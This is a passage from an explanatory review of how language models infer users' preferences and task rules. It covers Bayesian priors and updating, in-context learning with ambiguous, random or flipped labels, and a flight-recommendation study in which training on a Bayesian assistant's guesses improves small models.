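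Later studies mostly point the same way, though few test the same thing. In *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025), models played a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fraction of the average, often two thirds. Perfectly rational players who expect the same of each other all pick 0, but real people pick higher numbers. In one earlier experiment with 18 players, students picked 29 on average. Most of the models picked lower numbers than people had against the same kinds of opponents, with Llama-3.1-8B as the exception. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* describes them as playing "too smart" and losing. But the prompts told each model that it had the same skills and intelligence as its opponents, so a low number may partly reflect the model's own reasoning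 rather than its view of students.

Newer models have become more rational in their own choices. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took gambles 99% of the time when their expected value was higher than a sure payment and 3% of the time when it was lower. The figures for GPT-4o-mini were 83% and 54%. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models with a reasoning mode were consistently more rational than those without. But Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models answered questions about beliefs more rationally and questions about preferences more like people do. None of these three results shows what the models expect of users, because a model could choose perfectly itself and still predict that people won't.

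Models can also infer a preference from choices that reveal almost nothing about it. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about two invented currencies of equal value, and reported that people had preferred 12 units of one to 11 of the other. Almost anyone would choose the 12 units, whichever currency they liked, but the models still favoured the chosen currency in their own later decisions. The prompt had also said that people tend to treat the currencies differently, which gave the models some reason to suspect a preference, so the study probably overstates the error. Even so, the listed choices had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should have added very little evidence of a preference.

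### Separating wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a model cannot learn the right β, or a better theory of human error, from behaviour alone, however many people it observes. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which says what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi=p(R)$, which specifies what the person does in every situation.

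For any reward function, some planner produces the observed policy π, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output π. More data don't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy. The traveller with two odd bookings may want airline miles and pursue them sensibly, may want cheap, quick flights and be terrible at booking them, or may want nothing and book by habit.

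Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones, and most of the paper argues that this fails here. Measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation. Any explanation that fits has to generate π, so it can't be much simpler than π itself. Three absurd explanations reach this minimum, because a few extra lines of code build them from π:

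- The person wants nothing and follows π regardless.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what π prescribes at each moment.
- The person is perfectly anti-rational and hates doing exactly that.

A sensible explanation also has to account for how strong each bias is, for example why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People disagree about such judgments across cultures and even with themselves, which suggests that π alone doesn't determine them. Every explanation also has a counterpart that is about as simple, in which the wants are reversed and the planner reverses them back. An assistant that picked this counterpart would work against the user on every point.

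It matters how an assistant separates a user's wants from the user's mistakes, because it has to act on the wants without the mistakes. A physicist who wants predictions can use any split between laws and starting conditions that predicts well. So the argument still holds even though physicists find good laws with the help of simplicity, and even though the history of the universe also splits into laws and starting conditions in countless silly ways.

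Critics can also dispute the claim that sensible explanations are more complex. If people's behaviour comes from wants and a flawed way of pursuing them, the shortest program for the behaviour might be built from those two parts, and the absurd explanations would have no advantage. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this claim as a conjecture, supported by examples, so the objection is serious. But it would only produce a tie, since the mirror image remains as simple as the original. A more radical reply is that people have no single reward function, in which case "what the traveller wants" is a useful summary rather than a hidden fact.

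People infer each other's wants daily and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and propose building a minimal set of them into machines. Language models may have learned many of them from text in which people explain their aims and regret their errors. GPT-4o's interpretations of people's choices closely match human ones, which fits that idea. If it did learn these assumptions from text, it probably also learned the human habit of assuming others are more rational than they are.

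A tester can't identify a model's prior from its answers alone, because almost any prior could produce those answers under some way of updating. The tester has to add assumptions, much as an assistant does when inferring a user's intent. Zhu and Griffiths assume random draws and a shared likelihood, and Cheng and colleagues assume that the prompts are uninformative. Experiments can check these assumptions separately, for instance by varying the starting point or stating the likelihood in the prompt.

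Engineers who need a working system pick an assumption and test whether it helps. *More Than Irrational* (2025) assumes that people act sensibly on beliefs distorted by limited memory, and infers both the memory limit and the beliefs from their actions. When models are trained on people's choices between answers, developers usually assume one fixed β for all choices. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) instead varies β according to a language model's estimate of how likely each choice is to reflect a known bias. This improved what the system learned even when the estimates were imperfect. The paper acknowledges that reinterpreting people's choices risks paternalism, so it does this only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have found people to be less rational. An assistant has no such experiments to go on when inferring one traveller's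 preferred airline, and if it dismisses the two odd bookings as mistakes, it may be dismissing what the traveller wants.

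## Examples that fit more than one rule

A few examples often fit several rules, so an assistant can be unsure what users want even when they never make mistakes. If both of the traveller's odd bookings were afternoon flights with the same airline, the traveller may be loyal to the airline or may dislike early mornings. Researchers have studied this ambiguity mostly with sorting tasks, in which a model is given some labelled texts and has to label a new one.

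### Four reviews and a fifth

Suppose a user pastes in four labeled reviews. Two praise films and are labeled 1, and two complain about restaurants and are labeled 0. The user may be sorting by sentiment (1 for praise) or by topic (1 for films). If the next review praises a restaurant, the sentiment rule gives it a 1 and the topic rule gives it a 0.

Both rules fit the four labels equally well, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior equals the prior. If the model starts with odds of 9 to 1 for sentiment, the odds are still 9 to 1 after the four reviews, and the model should give the label 1 a probability of about 90%. Four hundred more reviews of the same two kinds would not change the odds. A tester who looked only at the number of examples might wrongly conclude that the model was failing to update.

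Now the user labels the fifth review 0. If users mislabel one review in 21, this label has a probability of 20/21 under the topic rule and 1/21 under the sentiment rule. That factor of 20 moves the odds for the sentiment rule from 9:1 to 9:20, and its probability falls from 90% to 31%. A second example of this kind moves the odds to 9:400, a probability of about 2%. So the prior alone decides between the rules while the examples are ambiguous, but two clear examples should outweigh even a fairly strong prior.

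### Which rule the models followed

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave two versions of GPT-3, the base model davinci and the post-trained text-davinci-002, prompts that each contained 16 labeled reviews. The labels fitted both sentiment and one other rule, such as topic, length or final punctuation. They then tested the models on 1,200 reviews for which the two rules disagreed.

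Text-davinci-002 followed sentiment for 92% of the test reviews when the alternative rule was topic, and for about 98% or more with every other alternative. The base model split almost evenly between sentiment and topic (56% to 44%) but strongly favoured sentiment over the other alternatives. The models always output the label to which they assigned the higher probability, so these percentages aren't posterior probabilities. A model that assigned the sentiment rule a probability of only 51% could still follow it every time.

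Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models toward the other rule. They replaced half of the examples with ones that fit only the other rule, stated that rule in an instruction, or added a short explanation to each example. The table shows how often text-davinci-002 followed the other rule.

| Other rule | Ambiguous examples only | Half the examples clear | Instruction | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
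| Topic | 8% | 99% | 99% | 74% |
| Words in capitals | 2% | 44% | 38% | 44% |
| Contains a certain word | 2% | 34% | 31% | 33% |
| Length | 1% | 24% | 19% | 57% |
| Final punctuation | 1% | 2% | about 15% | 50% |

Eight clear examples with a likelihood ratio of 20 each would multiply the odds by about 26 billion. Any reasonable prior should give way to that, as it did for topic. For punctuation, the model behaved as if the rule were impossible or the examples contained almost no evidence for it. The instruction helps to explain why. Stating the rule outright should make the prior irrelevant, yet the model still followed punctuation only about 15% of the time. Much of the difficulty was therefore probably in applying the rule rather than in guessing it. (The 50% in the last column is hard to interpret, since a model that gave every review the same label would also score 50%.)

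The same eight examples moved the base model further, to 27% for punctuation and 65% for length. Post-training may have made the newer model harder to steer, though the two models also differed in their pretraining data.

The models' preferences also varied with the task. For pairs of sentences, the default rule was whether the first sentence implied the second. Text-davinci-002 usually followed this rule, but the base model more often followed other features, such as whether the text came from a government document or a novel. On toxic comments, neither model had a clear overall preference. A tester therefore can't assume that a model will favour the rule people find obvious.

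### People and an ideal learner

An even prior makes it easier to see how well a model uses the evidence. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) introduced AmbiBench, a test built from simple sentences with two features each. "The duck is in the canyon", for example, has an animal and an outdoor location. One feature, chosen at random, determined whether the label was X or Y. The instruction either named that feature or read only "category withheld".

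With two ambiguous examples and an instruction that named the feature, people were right every time on five of the six features. Text-davinci-002 and its successor, text-davinci-003, did almost as well. The other models did poorly, including smaller post-trained ones and the 175-billion-parameter base model davinci. When the instruction didn't name the feature, people mostly scored about 50%, as expected with ambiguous examples, but they were always right when the feature was negation (whether the sentence contained a "not"). Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation stands out to people, but with fewer than ten people per feature, this is only weak evidence of a human prior.

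In a longer test, models and people labelled 20 sentences in a row and saw the correct answer after each. Since the features varied independently, each sentence after the first had a 50% chance of distinguishing the two rules, so after five sentences both rules still fitted only one time in 16. An ideal learner would nearly always know the rule by then. Text-davinci-002 did better than the people, but all the models did considerably worse than the ideal learner.

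Training can narrow this gap. Tamkin and colleagues trained davinci on 272 ambiguous prompts about four of the features and tested it on the other two. It matched text-davinci-002 overall and seemed to do better over the first eight examples. Training on similar prompts in which only one feature varied did not help. Davinci had apparently learned to allow for both rules until an example fit only one of them, and it could do this with features absent from its training prompts.

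Asking a model which rule it is following may not reveal the rule. After 20 examples, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 often failed to name the withheld category, even though they labelled the sentences well.

In an experiment closer to ordinary use, text-davinci-002 saw two requests to create online storage, for Sato Tamotsu and Yuki Hashimoto, with commands that placed both in a Japanese data centre. The next request was for someone with a name that wasn't Japanese, such as Margaret Richards. The examples fit both a rule that stores everything in Japan and a rule that stores data near each person. The model sometimes chose Japan and sometimes another region, and it chose another region far more often for white American names than for Indian or Greek ones. After one more example with a name of the same origin, also stored in Japan, the model nearly always chose Japan for other names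 of that origin. In this case the prior was weak enough for a single example to override, but the user would first have had to notice the wrong region in a long command.

### Random and flipped labels

Instead of using ambiguous examples, *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the correct labels in prompts of 16 examples with random ones. The study tested six models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 26 data sets and computed each model's answers in two ways. Random labels lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly all cases. Replacing the example texts with unrelated ones often lowered it more, by 3 to 16 points. Min and colleagues concluded that the models rely on the examples mainly for the format, the possible labels and the kind of text, and may take the rule itself from pretraining.

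That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. Random labels fit the usual sentiment rule about as often as they fit its reverse. A reasoner that notices the labels are unreliable has no reason to switch rules, so it would keep giving the usual answers, but with less confidence. If only right and wrong answers are counted, this reasoner looks the same as a model that ignores the labels. The average also obscures larger effects. In the most extreme case, with financial news, random labels lowered the score by nearly 14 points.

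Flipped labels are a better test because they consistently contradict the usual rule. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels in prompts with 16 examples per class, so that praise was labeled "negative", and scored the answers against the true labels. Text-davinci-002's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. If it had reversed every answer, it would have scored 9.7%, so it mostly adopted the new rule. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, fell as low as 31%. The GPT-3 base models fell only to about chance, and many smaller models hardly changed. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override expectations from pretraining emerges as models get larger. However, post-trained versions of PaLM never fell below chance.

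Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured the probabilities models gave to the labels with every number of examples that fit in the prompt. Random labels almost always made the predictions worse if the model could do the task at all. For Llama-2-70B on film reviews, random labels lowered the average log probability of the right label by 0.51, a drop of about 40% in its typical probability. Kossen and colleagues think Min and colleagues missed this because they looked only at the chosen answers, used 16 examples and tested few large models. On some tasks, performance may also have been too close to guessing to fall much.

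Kossen and colleagues tested models on examples with flipped labels. The models predicted the new labels better than chance, but with less certainty than ordinary labels. This gap in certainty stopped shrinking before the prompt was full. Telling the models about the flip helped at first, but not once they had seen many examples. Kossen and colleagues infer that examples can't eliminate the effect of expectations from pretraining.

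Another experiment by Kossen and colleagues suggests a possible reason for the plateau. When the labels switched halfway between ordinary and flipped, in either direction, the models favoured whichever rule they had seen most recently. Suppose old examples fade, as in the coin-flip experiments, while the prior does not. If each flipped example multiplies the odds against the usual rule by 1.3, and each older example loses 12% of its weight at every step, the evidence never exceeds the equivalent of about eight examples. A prior of 9 to 1 in favour of the usual rule then ends up at about even odds, however long the prompt. Without fading, 32 examples would reduce the probability of the usual rule to 0.2%. Kossen and colleagues did not test this explanation, but an ordinary prior combined with fading examples could produce a plateau that looks permanent.

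### Recognising a task or learning a new one

These studies seem to disagree about whether models learn from labels. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) resolved much of the disagreement by separating two abilities. In task recognition, a model sees reviews and the words "positive" and "negative", recognises the task and applies what it already knows. In task learning, it works out from the examples which inputs go with which labels. The table shows how a model that judges sentiment correctly 90% of the time would score if it had only one of these abilities.

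| Labels in the prompt | Recognition only | Learning only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 90% |
| Random | 90% | 50% |
| Flipped, scored against the true labels | 90% | 10% |
| Arbitrary symbols, scored against the symbols | 50% | 90% |

Correct labels can't separate recognition from learning, so ordinary benchmarks had not settled the question. Pan and colleagues used random labels to measure recognition and arbitrary symbols to measure learning, on 16 data sets and three model families. With random labels, even a model with 350 million parameters beat guessing by about 10 points after eight examples, but neither larger models nor more examples improved the scores much. With arbitrary symbols, small models did badly, and scores rose steeply with model size and the number of examples. With 32 examples, the largest models did better with arbitrary symbols than with random labels.

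Min and colleagues, who used mostly small models and 16 examples, saw mainly recognition, while Wei and colleagues saw learning appear in larger models. Kossen and colleagues also demonstrated learning directly, by showing that models could learn which of two team members had written a private message, a task that could not have been in the training data. The researchers still disagree about small models. Kossen and colleagues found that labels affected many of these models that the other studies had described as insensitive, because changes in a model's probabilities do not always show up in its accuracy.

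*A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares this distinction to the one between transformers that average over a fixed set of training tasks and transformers that go beyond them. In the survey's account, a model either uses Bayesian inference to select a rule it learned in pretraining or fits a new rule to the examples. The boundary is blurry, however. Pan and colleagues point out that a model may handle arbitrary symbols by linking them to a concept it already has, such as sentiment. The model then only has to learn from the examples which symbol stands for which sentiment.

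In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition went with worse in-context learning. They also combined two small models adaptively, and the combination outperformed a model with more than twice as many parameters. So a model's balance between old rules and new ones depends on how its training went as well as on its size.

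### What still holds

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) repeated the flipped-label test on eight newer open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Its main claim is that the models never override the usual meanings of labels. But its "override rate" counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, and no answer can match both, so the rate is always zero. However, with eight flipped examples, the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 90% to 47% on one set of film reviews and from 92% to 48% on another. It followed the flipped labels about half the time, roughly as the GPT-3 base models had done. One flipped example lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40, so adding examples was still having an effect when the test stopped.

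*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for small models: all the models it tested improved at predicting flipped labels, including two with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters. A model can improve without following the new rule most of the time, so the two results may be compatible.

The claim that labels hardly matter holds only for accuracy on familiar tasks, and mostly with small models. The finding that small models have trouble reversing familiar labels after a few examples still holds. It is still unclear whether today's strongest models show the plateau that Kossen and colleagues found. A model that reasons in writing could note that the labels are reversed and apply the reversed rule, which none of the models in the early experiments had a chance to do.

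Examples don't reliably teach a model how to choose between explanations. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) tested whether models find simple hypotheses that explain a set of observations. Eight worked examples as complex as the test question helped models with harder problems, but simpler examples didn't significantly improve their results.

For current assistants, the more practical problem is an instruction that can be read in several ways. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five set-ups of the coding agents OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex on 69 families of tasks in running software systems. The researchers varied how clearly the instruction expressed the intent and identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do, but kept the correct safe action the same. Agents acted on the wrong thing mainly because the target was unclear, and cues about the possible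 damage had only a weak effect. Widely used agents therefore still guess in unclear cases.

An agent can also ask the user which reading they meant, which the early label experiments did not allow. At odds of 9 to 1, the likelier reading is wrong 10% of the time, so asking is worthwhile if the inconvenience to the user is less than a tenth of the harm a mistake would do. At odds of 9 to 20, that threshold rises to 31%. Whether an agent asks should therefore depend heavily on how much damage a mistake could do. An agent that overestimates the odds of the reading it favours will ask too rarely, even if that reading is usually right.

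Newer benchmarks deliberately include such ambiguity. *ClarEval* (2026) rewrites clear coding problems so that several programs would satisfy them. *AM-Bench* (2026) compares fully specified tasks with versions in which the goal, the context or a constraint is ambiguous or missing. Training can also make agents ask more often. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that asked before answering on 85.6% of vague instructions. An agent that always asked would score 100%, so the researchers also measured how often the trained agent correctly judged whether a question was needed. It was right 84% of the time across vague and clear instructions.

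### From labels to intent

Flipped labels are a poor guide to what a user wants. Suppose one user in a hundred swaps the two labels by accident, and one in a thousand wants them swapped. However many flipped examples the model sees, the swap is still ten times as likely to be accidental as intended, because both explanations fit the examples equally well. The best prediction of the next label is the flipped one in either case, but most of these users would be better served by the ordinary label or a question about the mix-up. A model that gives the ordinary label therefore fails a flipped-label test, even though it may be right about what the user wants.

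Ambiguous examples are a closer match, since people do want to sort by topic and by sentiment, but the tests still simplify the problem. AmbiBench has two candidate rules, and one of them is always right. A real user might be marking reviews that deserve a reply. The model may not have considered that rule, and the topic and sentiment rules could both happen to fit the user's examples. Labels are also less noisy than most choices. One clear label with a likelihood ratio of 20 overturns a prior of 9 to 1, while it takes two of the traveller's bookings, with a ratio of 7 each, to do the same. An error from a wrong prior will therefore usually last longer when a model learns from choices than from labels.

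The experimenters also chose all the examples, whereas an assistant can influence which ones it gets. A third afternoon flight with the usual airline would not show whether the traveller cares about the airline or the time of day. If the assistant offered a morning flight with that airline and an afternoon flight with another, the traveller's choice would help separate the two explanations.

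## Inferring a traveller's preferences from flight choices

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on almost the same problem as interpreting the traveller's two odd bookings. The models act as booking assistants for simulated users. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights and recommends one, and the user then reveals which one they wanted. The prompt explains that the user's preferences stay the same, that the model has to work them out, and that it should guess rather than ask for more information. After every round, the model also chooses from 100 new sets of three flights without feedback. Its accuracy is the share of these sets in which it picks the flight the user would choose, and random guessing scores 33%.

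Each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price, all rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A user's taste for each feature is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, where negative numbers mean a preference for low values, such as short flights or low prices. That makes $5^4=625$ combinations, or 624 simulated users without the one who is indifferent to everything. A user with tastes $\theta_k$ gives a flight $o$ with features $\phi_k(o)$ the score

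$$r(o)=\sum_{k=1}^{4}\theta_k\,\phi_k(o)$$

and always chooses the flight with the highest score. All 624 users are equally common, so people who like long, expensive flights turn up as often as people who like short, cheap ones.

With only 624 possible users, a program can apply Bayes' rule exactly. Qiu and colleagues' program, the Bayesian Assistant, starts by giving each user equal probability. After each choice, it rules out every user who would have chosen differently, then recommends the flight that scores highest under the average tastes of those who remain. Using the average is enough because a flight's expected score equals its score under the expected tastes.

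### One update by hand

A smaller version has only two features, duration and price, and a user's taste for each can be −1, 0 or 1. Excluding the user with 0 for both, there are eight possible users. Suppose flight A has a duration of 0.2 and a price of 0.7, flight B has 0.8 and 0.2, and flight C has 0.6 and 0.9.

| Taste for duration, price | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
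| −1, −1 | −0.9 | −1.0 | −1.5 | A |
| −1, 0 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 | A |
| −1, 1 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.3 | A |
| 0, −1 | −0.7 | −0.2 | −0.9 | B |
| 0, 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | C |
| 1, −1 | −0.5 | 0.6 | −0.3 | B |
| 1, 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | B |
| 1, 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.5 | C |

If the user picks B, the slow and cheap flight, three possible users remain, each with a probability of one third. Their average tastes are 0.67 for duration and −0.67 for price. The next round offers D (duration 0.9, price 0.6), E (0.3, 0.1) and F (0.5, 0.8), which score 0.20, 0.13 and −0.20 under those averages. The Assistant therefore recommends D, which is the right flight for two of the three possible users. If the user wants E instead, the only remaining possibility is someone who wants a low price and doesn't care about duration.

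Now suppose another assistant's prior makes that kind of user ten times as probable as each of the others. After the user chooses B, the assistant gives that kind of user a probability of 83% and recommends E. If the user wanted D, the recommendation is wrong, but the user's choice of D then reduces that probability to zero. These users never make mistakes, so an assistant that takes this into account can rule out a hypothesis after one contradictory choice, however probable it seemed at first. A wrong prior can therefore cause lasting errors in this task only if the model also treats choices as unreliable or fails to use them.

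### Accuracy after one round and after five

Qiu and colleagues tested eight models and 720 people. Each person played the assistant for one simulated user, and together they covered 48 of the 624 users.

| Accuracy | After round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
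| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

The Assistant's 81% isn't strictly an upper limit, since the Assistant maximises the expected score of its recommendation, not the chance of naming the user's exact choice. It is still far above every other result in the table. A fixed rule, such as always recommending the cheapest flight, should score a couple of points above 33%, because a flight that is extreme in one respect is rarely a user's middle choice and so is slightly more likely than the others to be the favourite. Gemma 2 9B scores 37%, barely better than such a rule.

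Qiu and colleagues conclude that models often plateau after a single round. This describes the small models well, but Llama 3 70B gained 13 points, which is more than the people gained and over half of the 23 points the Assistant gained.

Most of the follow-up checks used Gemma 2 9B, and none of them helped its recommendations much. Accuracy was still 37% after 30 rounds. It was 39% when the prompt told the model to reason step by step, and 36% when flights appeared as plain numbers instead of times and dollar amounts. The base model also scored 36%, so post-training isn't what ruined the recommendations. (The base model saw the earlier rounds as finished examples, a format in which the post-trained model also scored 36%.)

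Another check varied how much the choices reveal. Qiu and colleagues measured this by the rise in the log probability that the Assistant gives to the user's true tastes:

$$g=\log q(\theta^*\mid\text{options, choice})-\log q(\theta^*).$$

In the small example, the choice of B raises the probability of the true user from 1/8 to 1/3, a gain of 0.98 nats in log probability, and the choice of E adds another 1.10 nats. With highly informative sets of flights, the Assistant became almost perfect after five rounds, but the original Gemma 2 9B did no better than with uninformative sets. A model that only discounted the evidence should still have done better with stronger evidence.

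### What the models expect of travellers

Before showing two models any of a user's choices, Qiu and colleagues asked them what the user was likely to prefer, on a five-point scale for each flight feature. Gemini 1.5 Pro spread its probability widely but leaned toward cheap, short and early flights, which is plausibly what most travellers want. Gemma 2 9B put most of its probability on "no strong preference" for every feature except stops, where it moderately favoured fewer.

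Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) say in their own summary, *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, that untrained models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option. Gemma's stated prior doesn't contain that assumption, but its recommendations may depend on a different prior, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge.

The recommendations do fit typical people. Qiu and colleagues recruited 500 participants who rated their own tastes and then chose flights in five rounds. Most said they preferred cheap flights. The original models predicted the participants' choices well above chance before seeing any of them, and didn't improve afterwards. The original Gemma 2 9B scored about 60% on simulated users with tastes that participants had reported, compared with 37% across all 624 simulated users. So a model can give many real travellers fairly good advice without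 using their choices.

The model's prior makes it less accurate for users with unusual tastes. Qiu and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts accuracy after the last round from the distance between a user's tastes and the mean of the model's stated prior.

| Model | Change in accuracy per unit of distance |
|---|---|
| Original Gemma 2 9B | −10.46 points |
| Gemma after oracle teaching | 0.58 points (not significant) |
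| Gemma after Bayesian teaching | 1.48 points |
| Bayesian Assistant | 1.01 points |

The distances in the plots reach about 2, so the original model's slope implies a large gap between typical and atypical users. The Assistant shows no such gap, because its prior gives every taste and its opposite the same probability. The rows aren't fully comparable, because each model's distances are measured from its own prior. Gemma's stated prior is also nearly neutral about everything except stops, so the distance from it depends heavily on a user's preference about stops and may miss a bias about price.

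This penalty could come from over-shrinkage or from a model that ignores every choice and always recommends its default. Only a penalty from over-shrinkage should fade with more choices, but the regression covers only the last round, so it can't tell the two apart. Qiu and colleagues also plotted how much accuracy varies between users in each round. This variation shrank for the Assistant but stayed roughly constant for the original models, which suggests that the original models' defaults persist as they see more choices.

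One analysis of the results with real people scored recommendations against the participants' stated tastes instead of their actual choices, which were often inconsistent with those tastes. The original Gemma started out ahead of the Bayesian Assistant and both fine-tuned versions, then got worse as it saw more choices. Giving too much weight to a good prior would slow improvement, but on average it wouldn't cause a decline, so the choices must have affected the recommendations in some unhelpful way.

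### Stated beliefs against choices

After each round, Qiu and colleagues also had the models rate the user's taste for each feature on the same five-point scale. For open models, they read off the probability the model assigned to each number. They then fed these beliefs into the Bayesian Assistant's decision rule to see which flights it would recommend. The method treats the four tastes as independent, so it may miss part of what a model believes.

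After five rounds, choices based on Gemma 2 9B's stated beliefs were 48% accurate, against 37% for its direct recommendations. The figures were 50% and 42% for GPT-4.1 Mini, and 57% and 51% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. For most of the original models, the two methods picked the same flight less than half the time. For Llama 3 8B they agreed 32% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. People were inconsistent too, with 42% agreement, but choices based on their stated beliefs were no better than the ones they made directly.

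This gap could mean that Gemma infers the user's preferences correctly but doesn't act on them. Qiu and colleagues tested this by writing the Assistant's correct posterior into the prompt, so the model only had to choose a flight.

| Gemma 2 9B after five rounds | Model picks the flight | Exact calculation picks the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs formed by the model | 37% | 48% |
| Correct beliefs from the Bayesian Assistant | 38% | 81% |

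Giving Gemma the correct beliefs about the user raised the accuracy of its recommendations by only one point. Calculating the recommendations exactly from Gemma's own beliefs added 11 points. Gemma therefore has two separate problems, inaccurate beliefs and poor use of them, and fixing only one leaves accuracy far below 81%. Gemma also failed to repeat the correct beliefs faithfully. With the correct posterior in the prompt, its answers to questions about the user led to an accuracy of 62%.

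*Agentic-Priors* (2026) also found that an external calculation helps. Taking a prior from a model and updating it with a separate program was up to 18 percentage points more accurate than asking the model to predict choices directly.

### Which fault is it?

The second row of the table shows that Gemma 2 9B recommends the right flight only 38% of the time even when given the correct posterior. Its accuracy in the 30-round test would therefore stay near 37% whether or not it updated its beliefs, so the flat accuracy is poor evidence that it fails to update. The model's stated beliefs are better evidence, and using them to choose flights gave 48% accuracy after five rounds and 43% after thirty.

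The 48% score indicates that Gemma uses some of the evidence. Every taste is as common as its opposite among the simulated users, so a model relying only on a fixed prior couldn't score that well on average. But if Gemma were only giving its prior too much weight, it should have improved with 25 more rounds, and it did slightly worse. So the evidence affects its beliefs but doesn't accumulate. One possible cause is the forgetting that Gupta and colleagues found with coin flips, though nobody has tested this on flights.

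A wrong prior mean probably explains why unusual users fare worst, but it can't explain poor accuracy after 30 error-free choices. Overestimating how noisy choices are, or how similar travellers are, would slow learning but not stop it. The data therefore best support two of the five faults for Gemma 2 9B: failing to accumulate evidence, which is a form of non-updating, and failing to turn beliefs into recommendations. Over-shrinkage may also be present but masked by these two.

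The larger models may behave differently. Llama 3 70B improved from 45% to 58%, as one would expect from a model that updates too slowly, but the 30-round check used only Gemma 2 9B. Gemma's problem also depends on the material. In a shopping task with written product descriptions, the original Gemma model improved from 46% to 54% over five rounds, so it can learn something from feedback when the preferences concern words such as "machine washable" rather than trade-offs between numbers.

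In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to read the Assistant's probabilities from the internal activity of the same models. They found no sign of these probabilities in the original Gemma 2 9B. The 11-point gain from asking about preferences therefore probably arises because the question prompts the model to compute something it otherwise wouldn't, rather than because the model already has a good belief that it doesn't use when recommending. However, a linear probe can miss beliefs that the network stores in a more complicated form.

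### Teaching with guesses instead of answers

The weak results don't mean that these networks are incapable of the task. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three of the smaller models, training them further on 6,240 conversations, ten for each simulated user. In what they call oracle teaching, the assistant in these conversations always recommends the flight the user wants. In Bayesian teaching, it recommends the flight the Bayesian Assistant would, which is often wrong in the early rounds.

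| Accuracy after five rounds | Original | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, recommendations | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Gemma 2 9B, stated beliefs | 48% | 64% | 72% |
| Llama 3 8B, recommendations | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Llama 3 8B, stated beliefs | 47% | 66% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, recommendations | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, stated beliefs | 34% | 36% | 36% |

Both methods produced models that improve from round to round, but training on the Assistant's guesses worked better than training on the right answers. After Bayesian teaching, Gemma's accuracy rose from 57% in the first round to 76% in the fifth, close to the Assistant's 58% and 81%. Unusually, Qwen's recommendations improved by 31 points while its stated beliefs barely changed, so a model's stated beliefs can fail to reflect what it has learned.

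In theory, oracle teaching should work too, since minimising log loss on users' true choices also leads to the Bayesian prediction. But the true choices are noisy. Averaged over the five rounds, they differ from the Assistant's best guess about 40% of the time, for reasons that can't be inferred from the conversation. The Assistant's guess always follows from the conversation, so a model can learn the rule behind it from fewer examples. However, Qiu and colleagues report no significant improvement from adding more conversations, which suggests that noise isn't the whole explanation.

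They also tested whether wrong answers in the training data help simply by preventing the model from fitting the data too closely. When they replaced 40% of the oracle's recommendations with random wrong ones, Gemma reached only 45%, so it matters which mistakes the teacher makes.

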